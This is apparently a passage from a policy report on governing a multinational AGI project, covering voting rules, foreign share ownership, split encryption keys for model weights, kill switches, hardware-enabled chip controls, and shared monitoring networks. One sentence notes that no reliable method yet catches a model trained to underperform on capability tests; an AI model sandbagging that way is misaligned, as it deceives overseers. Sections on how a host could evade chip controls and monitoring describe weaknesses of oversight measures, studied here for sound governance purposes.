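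Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its values, and when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If all 100 shares carry votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach the required 66.7. But MacAskill does not specify how to count shares that nobody has bought or whose owners cannot vote, and whether the United States needs any support depends on that rule.

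| Shares that count towards the total | Total | US share | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders' and reserved shares | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders', reserved and 3 points bought by countries | 80 | 65.0% | 1.3 |
| All shares, all with votes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All shares, but only founders can vote | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other founders' 15 |

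With 52 shares, the United States would hold at least two-thirds of the votes as long as no more than 78 shares carried votes. The reserved shares probably carry none, because MacAskill's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and offers non-members in good standing only a share of the profits and some other benefits. If so, the founders would hold all the votes when the project opened, and the United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points for sale. If companies bought most of those points, the United States would keep its two-thirds permanently.

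Counting nonvoting shares in the total as well would cause the opposite problem. At the start, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' 15 points, so nearly any founder could block a major decision. If the eight had equal shares, the rule would in effect require unanimity. The clause defining which shares count, which negotiators might leave to their lawyers, could therefore determine whether the United States controls the project or New Zealand can veto its major decisions.

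### The founders' rule

MacAskill's main proposal has another safeguard, a double majority. At least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision. However the shares are counted, the United States would need five partners to pass such a decision, and any four founders could block it.

The draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill calls the note a work in progress. But on the most likely reading of the draft, the United States could make every major decision alone as long as few countries had bought shares. Those decisions include amending the treaty, so it could change the rule that puts half of the computing power in other countries, or the voting rules.

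The table compares the rules, assuming that only the nine founders vote and that the other eight have equal shares. The last row applies Intelsat's 1973 rules to the same countries.

| Rule for major decisions | US index | Index of each other founder | Can the US block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes (draft treaty) | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | 24.9% | 9.4% | Yes |
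| Intelsat's 1973 rules | 22.0% | 9.8% | No |

The founders' rule spreads power almost as much as the Intelsat cap, and the United States would give up less because it would keep its veto, so the rule is a sensible thing for allies to ask for. But the calculation overstates how widely the rule spreads power, because it assumes the founders vote independently. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If those five always voted together, they would need only one more founder to pass a major decision, and their joint index would be 79 percent. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have about 5 percent each and could block a major decision only if all four voted together.

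The United States could use its veto to prevent any punishment of itself, a problem the index does not measure. MacAskill counts enforcement of the treaty as a major decision, and the other members can never reach two-thirds without American votes. In 1946 Baruch wanted to deny the Soviet Union this same power over atomic violations. A rule that the accused country cannot vote on its own case would formally remove the problem, though members would still need a way to carry out the decision.

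MacAskill's list of major decisions also omits budgets, which Intelsat's largest member could not set alone under the 1964 treaty. The list doesn't include the start of a training run either, although his draft requires a supermajority for the safety policy that governs development, which might limit some runs. Partners who worry about a race would probably want a direct vote on each large run, since a vote on deployment may come too late if the developers can already use the model internally.

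Countries outside the founding group would have very little say. A board seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment, and the reserved shares would not count toward that because they are a gift. Half of those shares would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, India would receive only about 0.9 percent of the equity despite having more than a sixth of the world's people. Governments that complain of being left out of AI would receive some money from the project, but they would have to invest in it to take part in its decisions.

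### Selling shares to foreigners

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to share ownership that does not need a treaty. Under this model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world can buy their shares. The country where a company is based regulates it and promises not to seize it. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, regards the present situation as a rough version of this model and is partly arguing against moves away from it, such as nationalisation.

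Bostrom does not claim that worldwide share ownership would be equal, since the richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. But a project owned by the American government would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for an American state project, even if all Americans had equal stakes in it, and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and it is a poor guide to how much influence each country would have, because a government may have no influence over the shares that its richest citizens own.

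The model has practical advantages over an international organisation. Companies and investors already understand it, it does not need large amounts of public money, and it could begin at once. Bostrom also hopes that foreign owners would have less reason to race against a project or sabotage it. He admits that foreign participation is now far too low to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

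### Protection against seizure

Investors would need some assurance that the American government would not take over a company once it had built AGI. Bostrom suggests public pledges, laws and treaties against both nationalisation and punitive taxes. The company could also keep some of its data centres, intellectual property and model weights abroad, so that no single government could seize everything. Wealthy and powerful American shareholders would also have reason to oppose a seizure.

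His main argument is that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue under it. International promises have been less reliable. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. In 1946, once the bomb existed, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense. This closely resembles the fear about a joint AGI project. However, Congress had not ratified the wartime agreements, so a formal treaty should be somewhat safer.

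Property rights have exceptions too. American presidents can freeze foreign assets in an emergency, and a government committee can stop foreigners from gaining control of a company. Bostrom himself describes how the government limits foreign investors' votes and access to information in defence firms. An AGI company would be an obvious candidate for the same treatment.

Compensation may also be the wrong remedy. Bostrom cites the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux and which the United States seized after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Bostrom uses the case to show that treaties are fragile, but it also shows that a court may award money a century later instead of returning what was taken. A fair price for seized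 AGI shares might satisfy a pension fund, but it would not restore the protection from American domination that a government had bought them to get.

### Why shares do not give control

Even without a seizure, a shareholder can own much of a company and control very little of it. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Everyone could buy the ordinary shares, while the company might reserve the most powerful ones for its founders and other key parties. If foreigners owned 99 ordinary shares and a founder owned one 1,000-vote share, the foreigners would get 99 percent of the profits but only 9 percent of the votes. Their Banzhaf index would be zero under ordinary majority rule, because the founder could decide every vote alone. Bostrom would prefer to spread the votes widely, but existing companies often concentrate them. In June 2025, investors worldwide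 could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but small groups held the controlling votes.

He also suggests that no foreign country should own more than perhaps 20 percent. This cap would prevent a rival government from buying control, but it would not limit the American government's power to regulate. The United States could forbid a product, stop a new model from being developed or ban its sale abroad. Foreign shareholders might then profit from a technology that their own countries could not use. Owning Anthropic shares would not have restored anyone's access in June 2026, because the company had to obey the order whoever owned it.

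Bostrom answers part of this objection by pointing out that a company's project would face two possible vetoes, one from the company and one from its host government, while a state project would face only one. The company's veto is a real check on the American government and may protect Americans from an abuse of power. But foreign governments hold neither veto. They can regulate AI in their own markets, put diplomatic pressure on Washington or vote their shares, but none of these is likely to stop a determined host government.

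In a discussion below the paper, one reader warned that the company's leaders might build a superintelligence that favoured them over the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials, university department heads and NGO executives sometimes misuse their positions too, so this counts against his model only if companies are worse. The comparison seems fair, but minority shareholders usually rely on courts and regulators for protection, and in this case both would be American.

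A government that mainly wants a share of the wealth can get it faster by buying stock than by negotiating a treaty. But the company would pay most of its tax in the United States, whereas a treaty could exempt a joint project's profits. MacAskill's founders' rule offers more to a government that wants a say over the AI itself, provided the rule is in the treaty. Bostrom thinks countries could combine both approaches, and that data centres outside the United States would strengthen either one. If the United States broke its promises, the host countries could seize the data centres as a last resort.

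## Splitting physical and technical control between countries

A vote cannot stop a host government that has occupied the data centre and copied the model weights. MacAskill's plan for Forethought therefore adds physical and technical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights, and at least six of those countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

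His draft treaty contains only the rule about location, with no mention of kill switches or encryption. The plan itself includes encryption only "if technically feasible". Governments negotiating from this draft would have to add the two safeguards most likely to matter if the host breaks the treaty.

### Half the computers abroad

Putting half of the project's compute abroad would be a real concession by the United States, since about 72 percent of the world's compute is now there. But the rule applies only to the project's compute. All countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the world's compute. If they put all of it into the project and the United States matched it, the United States would still have 54 percent outside the project. Abecassis and colleagues use older figures, which give the other countries only 10 percent and would leave the United States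 with 65 percent outside the project.

New data centres could change this balance. The project would need many of them, because MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He would keep the other half in the United States partly because electricity is cheaper there than in most other likely founding countries and supply is easier to expand.

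Since American companies must obey American orders wherever their data centres are, partner countries would need to own and staff their half. They should also spread it across several countries. The draft treaty would allow all of it to be in one country, such as Canada, which the United States could then pressure.

If the United States seized its half, the partners' half would be most useful if they could keep running the AI there. To do that, they would need to be able to decrypt the weights without American permission.

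### How key splitting works

MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method from 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret key and give each founder a share of the key.

Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*. Each country gets one point on the line:

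- Country A gets the point where *x* is 1 and *y* is 8.
- Country B gets the point where *x* is 2 and *y* is 11.
- Country C gets the point where *x* is 3 and *y* is 14.

Two points determine a line, so A and B together can see that it rises by 3 at each step. They go back one step from 8 and find the key, 5. Country A cannot do this alone, because lines through its single point cross the axis at every possible height. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that a single share gives no information about the key.

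To require six shares, the project would replace the line with a curve whose equation includes powers of *x* up to the fifth. It takes six points to determine such a curve. Any six of the nine founders could then recover the key, and any four could block the rest by withholding their shares, but no founder could do either alone.

The American share would count for no more than New Zealand's. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States, so its partners could unlock the weights against its wishes, even though it has a veto in the project's major votes. Washington would probably want a veto here too. To provide one, the project could split the key into two parts, give one to the United States, and share the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five of them could recover it. The United States still could not unlock the weights alone, but it could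 make the computers abroad useless by refusing to cooperate.

Key splitting has its own risks. If four founders lost their shares, nobody could ever decrypt the stored weights. An American intelligence agency that stole five other shares could combine them with its own to decrypt the weights. The founders would also have to generate the key jointly, since a single person or company that created it could keep a copy.

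The method is well tested on a smaller scale. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has used it since 2010 to protect backups of the master key that secures the address system. Seven people from different countries hold shares, and any five can help restore a backup. But the working copies of the key are in two secure facilities in the United States, where staff use them without the shares.

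### Once the weights are in use

An AI project would have the same problem with its working copies. Chips have to decrypt the weights to run a large model at a useful speed, and whoever controls the machines then may be able to copy the weights. The weights are also readable during training. Key splitting therefore protects a stored model much better than a running one. Once a host has a readable copy, the other founders cannot revoke its access.

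Protecting weights is hard even with a friendly government's help. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that companies may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government assistance. As host of a joint project, the United States would be best placed to provide that help, but it would also be the government its partners feared. The partners could post their own engineers at the American sites to watch for copying, but those engineers could do little more than report it.

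The host could also train the model again without stealing anything. Suppose the original training took 90 days on all the project's chips and that training speed is proportional to the number of chips. The United States could repeat it in 180 days on its half of the chips. If it requisitioned an equal number of commercial chips, or if its researchers had found algorithms twice as efficient, it would need only 90 days.

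That delay would still be valuable if the partners could run and improve the existing model in the meantime. But they would need researchers who understood the system, and he proposes contracting out development to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which are American or American-owned. The US government could order a contractor to stop helping foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Partners could reduce this risk by having their own staff work on every part of the system, but that would also spread the secrets the project was trying to protect.

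### How many countries should be able to stop the project

Kill switches would not depend on keeping the weights secret. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal for a multinational AGI consortium, included one for halting AI development or withdrawing a model in an emergency. The consortium would have used it against a dangerous AI, whereas MacAskill's founders could also use theirs against one another. He does not specify whether one founder could trigger the switch alone, or whether it would cut the power or destroy the chips.

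A switch that any founder can use alone will sometimes stop the project for no good reason. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 2 percent chance each year of trying to stop it wrongly, whether by mistake, through hacking or as blackmail. If any one founder can act alone, the chance of a wrongful stop each year is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17 percent. If two must act, it falls to about 1.3 percent.

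Requiring two founders also makes a justified stop less likely. Suppose the United States seizes the project, and each of the other eight founders has an independent chance of noticing in time and daring to use the switch. The table shows the results for chances of 50 percent and 20 percent. All these figures are illustrative.

| Founders needed | Wrongful stop in one year | Wrongful stop within ten years | Seizure stopped, if each partner has a 50% chance of acting | Seizure stopped, if each has a 20% chance |
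|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 84% | 99.6% | 83% |
| Two | 1.3% | 12% | 96% | 50% |
| Three | 0.06% | 0.6% | 86% | 20% |

If the partners are fairly bold, requiring two of them to act prevents most wrongful stops and reduces protection very little, but if they are timid, it makes the switch much less useful. However, the partners would not act fully independently. The same false report could alarm several governments at once, which makes wrongful stops more likely than the table shows when two or three must act. An American threat could also frighten all of them. A reasonable compromise would be to let any one founder pause the system for a few days, with a limit on repeated pauses, and to require several founders for anything permanent.

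In a footnote to the newsletter version of the plan, also from Forethought, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. He offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' planned investments, the eight partners could together destroy about 22 percent of the chips. A mistake by one partner would destroy less than 3 percent on average, but the United States would keep more than three-quarters of the computing power even if all eight destroyed their chips. The alternative would protect the partners much better if they owned half of the chips.

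A kill switch in an American data centre also has a practical weakness. The stop signal must pass through cables and equipment on American soil, where the host could block it. Engineers can avoid this by designing the chips to stop unless they regularly receive new permission to run.

### Putting the controls in the chips

The simplest control of this kind checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Members of a joint project could use this to check that chips meant for Europe had not been moved to America, but not to learn what the chips were doing.

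Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed the method in September 2026 as a way to enforce American export controls. *Tracking AI Chips* found it the most robust way to check location remotely, at a manageable but significant cost. It also warned that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommended physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET would have a third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau would certify the operator. Partners in a joint project would want to choose the operator together.

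Secure enclaves could guard against copying. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The project could release the key to the weights only to enclaves, so that the weights would be readable nowhere else. Cloud companies already sell enclave-based services, known as confidential computing. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the version for AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Any project training a frontier model would need it to, because such training uses many thousands of chips. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs.

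Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A tamper-proof case would contain the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, check what the chip was doing and block anything that broke the rules. A separate mechanism, which nobody could trigger remotely, would erase the secret keys inside if someone tried to open the case. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

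The guarantee processor would stop the AI chip from working unless it received a software update every few months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the power to write the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". In a project with nine founders, the chips might accept an update only if six governments had signed it digitally. The chips could also block a large training run until several states had approved it. If a host ignored a vote, its chips would then stop working.

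If permission to use the data centres lasted three months, a host country could seize them just after an update and use them until the permission ran out. At MacAskill's extreme rate of progress, algorithms could become almost 18 times as efficient in that time. The founders could shorten the interval, but then a brief political quarrel or a technical fault could shut down the whole project.

FlexHEGs could also help countries that fear losing access. A leading developer could place its model on chips in another country, which could then use the model privately and irrevocably but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. An order like the one in June 2026 could not switch off such a model unless the United States controlled the updates, in which case it could end access by refusing to sign the next one. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible basic rule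 for the chips, and a country relying on a foreign model would want this rule to cover its use.

They are confident that some version is technically feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider less demanding designs, including additions to existing chips and software-only changes. These could arrive sooner, but software alone is a weak defence against a government that physically possesses the machines. Petrie and colleagues would like chips to halt training when a model becomes too capable, but even with better hardware, nobody yet has a reliable way to catch a model that developers have trained to do badly on capability tests.

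### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China's reaction to much simpler controls suggests how other governments might respond to these. In May 2025 members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify the location of advanced AI chips and so make it harder to smuggle them to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. Backdoors are hidden ways to reach or control a chip from outside.

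According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited the American lawmakers' demands for tracking. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows that the regulator also said American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) also connected the summons with the bill. The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or remotely shut down.

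Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips contain nothing that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that chips should never have such functions because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

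That objection also applies to MacAskill's kill switches. If each of nine governments can use a switch alone, attackers can trigger it by hacking or deceiving any one of them, which is another reason to require more than one government to act.

Nvidia also mentioned the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that was designed to let the government read users' messages and in which researchers found serious flaws. It too used key splitting, with two agencies each holding half of the key to every device. But both agencies belonged to the US government, so the split did not protect foreign users from it. Key splitting protects partners only if the holders of the key's parts are independent of one another.

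Since then, American measures have confirmed part of the Chinese suspicion. In March 2026 a House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could use location signals, on-site audits or another method. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In mid-November negotiators were still deciding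 whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law to require it, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. In August 2025, Nvidia had distinguished optional software under the user's control from hardware controls that it considered dangerous. The new requirement makes tracking software compulsory for some foreign customers but not for American ones.

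*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had also issued rules that month requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. One of these countries, Singapore, was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. A sales executive at an American company with a base in Malaysia worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He would still accept the tracking tool if it helped his customers get approval, so buyers may tolerate one-sided controls when they badly want the chips.

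None of this shows that Nvidia's chips contain a remote kill switch. Fleet Intelligence checks where chips are, and smuggling is a real problem for the United States. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20. But China was right to expect that American officials would seek to track exported chips. If the United States alone designs a device that could also enforce rules, and alone signs its updates, a government in China's position has little reason to accept it.

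### What outside inspectors could check

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the full design of flexHEGs and letting every party monitor how factories make them. Experts from any country could then search the design for hidden functions, compile the published code themselves, and compare the result with the software the governments were about to sign. This would make a deliberate backdoor much harder to hide, although experts can still overlook flaws in open designs.

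The main AI chip's design might remain a company secret, but this would matter less than it does now because any data the chip sent out would have to pass through the open guarantee processor. A malicious chip might still hide information in output that looked normal.

Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to watch production, then examine the circuits of randomly chosen finished devices under a microscope, which destroys the devices. If 1 percent of the devices had secret alterations, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered device. If only 1 in 10,000 were altered, the chance would be about 3 percent.

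Random checks are therefore good at exposing cheating that needs many altered chips, such as a secret training run, but much worse at preventing the theft of weights. One altered device that received the key might be enough to leak the whole model, and the host could try to get such a device into its own data centre. To prevent this, partners would have to track each device from the factory to the data centre and keep watching it there. They would also need other ways to look for data centres that used older chips without any controls, since inspecting new chips would not reveal them.

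Most of this technology does not exist yet. Companies sell confidential computing, and Nvidia's tracking software is in wide use, but neither gives several governments joint control over an AI system. FlexHEGs were still a research proposal in 2025, when ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work by Petrie and colleagues. Petrie and colleagues called for a concentrated effort to develop production-ready devices. A joint project that began before those devices were ready would have to rely mainly on foreign data centres, split keys for stored weights and partner engineers inside the American sites.

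## Filtered oversight of shared monitoring

Secure enclaves and split keys can protect a monitoring network's data as well as a model's weights. They make it easier to set up filtered oversight, in which overseers receive only agreed findings, not the raw data. Airport sniffer dogs work roughly like this. If a dog walks past a suitcase without reacting, security staff learn that it probably contains no explosives, but they learn nothing else about its contents. If a shared network could do the same for laboratories or data centres, the United States would gain much less from hosting it.

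### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call the general aim structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system achieves it by enforcing agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. A secret ballot does this with paper and a locked box, letting everyone learn the total without revealing how any individual voted.

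With ordinary data sharing, the owner can no longer control how the data is used once someone else has a copy. Sharing useful facts also exposes private ones, as when a driving licence that proves someone's age also reveals their address. A trusted third party can look at everything and pass on only the relevant part, but then someone has to oversee the third party. American intelligence exploited these weaknesses in Iraq when it hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera system.

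Cryptography can sometimes replace the third party. Suppose three countries want to know their total number of unexplained pneumonia cases, but none wants to reveal its own figure. A country with 12 cases splits the number into three random-looking parts, such as 50, −70 and 32. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two countries. They do the same with their own figures. Each country then adds up the three parts it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to the true total. This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation.

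The method hides the inputs, but the output can still reveal them. If two of the countries share their case counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total to find the third country's. Trask and colleagues therefore treat the privacy of the inputs and the privacy of the output as separate problems. Members also need proof that the data are genuine and that the computer ran the agreed calculation, as well as rules about who can change the system. These cryptographic methods are slow for large calculations, so a network that used a big AI model would probably have to rely on secure enclaves, which require its members to trust the chip.

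### Controls on what investigators can learn

Drexler (2024), in *Security without Dystopia*, describes six controls that designers can combine. In a network that watched laboratories for secret weapons work, they might look like this:

- Redaction: software removes the names of laboratories, staff and customers before anyone reads a record.
- Query limits: investigators may ask about only 100 laboratories a month, so looking at 10,000 would take them more than eight years.
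- Query filters: the system answers questions about equipment for growing dangerous bacteria but refuses questions about how a company makes its vaccine.
- Time windows: investigators can see the past three months of records, while older ones stay sealed.
- Pattern discovery: an AI model reads everything inside a sealed environment and sends out only a short description of anything suspicious.
- Permissions that need several keys: a laboratory's name stays hidden until, say, five of nine countries use their shares of a key.

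The controls depend on one another. If a filter allows yes-or-no questions about a factory's output, ten well-chosen questions are enough to place the output in one of 1,024 ranges. A limit on the number of questions about each site would prevent this.

In Drexler's example of domestic policing, an AI model looks for signs of a planned attack, investigators ask a few questions about each case, and strong evidence gives them access to more data, much as a subpoena does. Banks and census offices already use several of these controls, but nobody has tested them all together on a security problem of this size. Drexler also points out that hostile states have used cruder versions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's aircraft photograph military sites, with limits on the number of flights and the quality of the cameras.

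### The nuclear test-ban network

The largest working example of shared monitoring is the International Monitoring System of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It will have 337 stations and laboratories, of which 307 were operating in February 2026. The system detects ground vibrations, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. According to CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, it can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, or about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

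Each host country owns and runs its stations and sends the data to Vienna. The data centre there must give every member equal and timely access to all raw and processed data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which explains the treaty from the American side. The centre also produces lists of events, including a screened list that leaves out events that look natural, such as earthquakes deeper than anyone could drill. Screening saves small countries a lot of work without hiding anything, because the full list and the raw data remain available.

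The treaty forbids the centre's staff to say whether a country has broken the rules, and members judge for themselves. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) explain in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the International Atomic Energy Agency works differently. Its inspectors see confidential information about nuclear plants and report violations to the agency's leadership and board, but its agreements forbid it to pass the confidential information to any state. The agency is therefore the closer precedent for filtered oversight. Equal access suits the test-ban network because records of ground vibrations expose few secrets, but records from inside a laboratory would expose many more.

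Governments still argued over American power despite equal access. During the negotiations, some wanted to exclude evidence from "national technical means", a country's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence equipment, because they expected the countries with the most equipment to use it selectively. The United States insisted on including this evidence and won. A member may request an inspection based on the network's data, its own intelligence or both. The governments that objected obtained a reference to respect for sovereignty, but the United States thought it added no new restriction.

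The sceptics did get a check on how a strong state can use its evidence. The treaty's Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote for it. Some negotiators had wanted inspections to go ahead automatically unless the council voted against them. Under the compromise, the United States could start the process with secret evidence, but it would have to persuade many other governments. Chalmers and Wingo note that this may be hard, because a state may be unable to share such evidence without revealing how it was obtained, and other states may not trust it.

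### The American accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur, its former test site, on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, who had presented the American bioweapons plan in Geneva two months earlier, made the accusation. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a shared station in Kazakhstan picked up a signal that day. The CTBTO confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for it to assess the cause with confidence.

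DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a cavity in hard rock might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

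The shared network could not stop the United States from drawing its own conclusion and acting on it. President Trump had already said in October 2025 that the country would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with others. But other countries and independent scientists had the same seismic data and could see that it was inconclusive. In Iraq, nobody outside American intelligence could examine what the hidden equipment had recorded. Equal access therefore limits a leading power by making it harder to convince others of a doubtful accusation.

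An inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty does not allow any until it enters into force, and nine countries, including China and the United States, still have to ratify it (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Until then, inspectors can only practise. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026 (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). Meanwhile, the American government is improving its own ability to detect small tests, and on 30 September it set off an underground chemical explosion for this purpose (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Any advantage it gains will be largest for the small events that the shared network cannot identify.

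### Information barriers

Warhead inspections need a much stricter filter. Inspectors may have to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but a warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. An information barrier puts the radiation detector and a simple computer inside a sealed case. The computer compares the measurement with criteria both sides have agreed on, and the inspectors see only a green or red light.

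American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian experts in 2000, using a classified weapon component. Britain and Norway later built one together and tried it on a harmless radioactive source that stood in for a weapon. No treaty has put one into regular use.

The host country worries that the box will leak the measurement, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to always show green. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They should choose before the measurement, because the host will not let them take away a box that has measured a real warhead.

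Another approach keeps the secret out of the electronics. Trask and colleagues cite a 2014 design by Glaser, Barak and Goldston that borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The inspectors shine neutrons through an object at a set of detectors. Suppose 300 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with a count of 700, so the total comes to 1,000. The host prepares every detector this way, so for a genuine warhead the inspectors see 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about its shape. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to the first detector would give a count of 1,150 there.

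The host could try to cheat by loading only 550 for the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the suspect object and which behind a warhead they know to be genuine. If the dishonest set ends up behind the genuine warhead, it shows 850. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection once, but only about a 3 percent chance of escaping it five times in a row. Researchers have demonstrated the principle with ordinary metal cubes.

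These designs work well because the question is narrow and the right answer never changes. But there is no single correct reading for a laboratory that makes vaccines or a data centre with a thousand customers. Experts can also check the simple program inside an information barrier line by line, which they cannot do with an AI model that has billions of weights.

### From 10,000 sites to an inspection

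In the earlier example, one of the 10,000 monitored laboratories was secretly making weapons. If five were, a sealed AI analyser with the same accuracy, flagging 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of innocent laboratories, would raise about 104 alerts, of which four or five would be real. Members would then examine about 1 percent of the laboratories, whereas without the analyser they might have examined all 10,000.

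A typical alert might read: "Site 4,217 has bought more equipment for drying bacteria than it needs for its declared vaccine production." A panel of analysts from several regions reads a redacted file in a secure room. The file shows the purchases and the declared production, but no name, address or recipe. If enough panel members find the case serious, they combine their keys to reveal the name and ask the government concerned for an explanation. If the answer is poor, the members vote on whether to inspect. If an inspection takes place, the inspectors report only whether they found a violation.

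The rates in the table are invented. The panel and the government's reply each mistakenly clear 10 percent of the remaining violators. The panel clears 90 percent of the innocent laboratories it reviews, and the reply clears half of the rest.

| Stage | Laboratories under suspicion | Violators among them | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 |
| After the AI analyser | 104 | 4.5 | 100 |
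| After the panel's review | 14 | 4.1 | 10 |
| After the government's reply | 9 | 3.6 | 5 |

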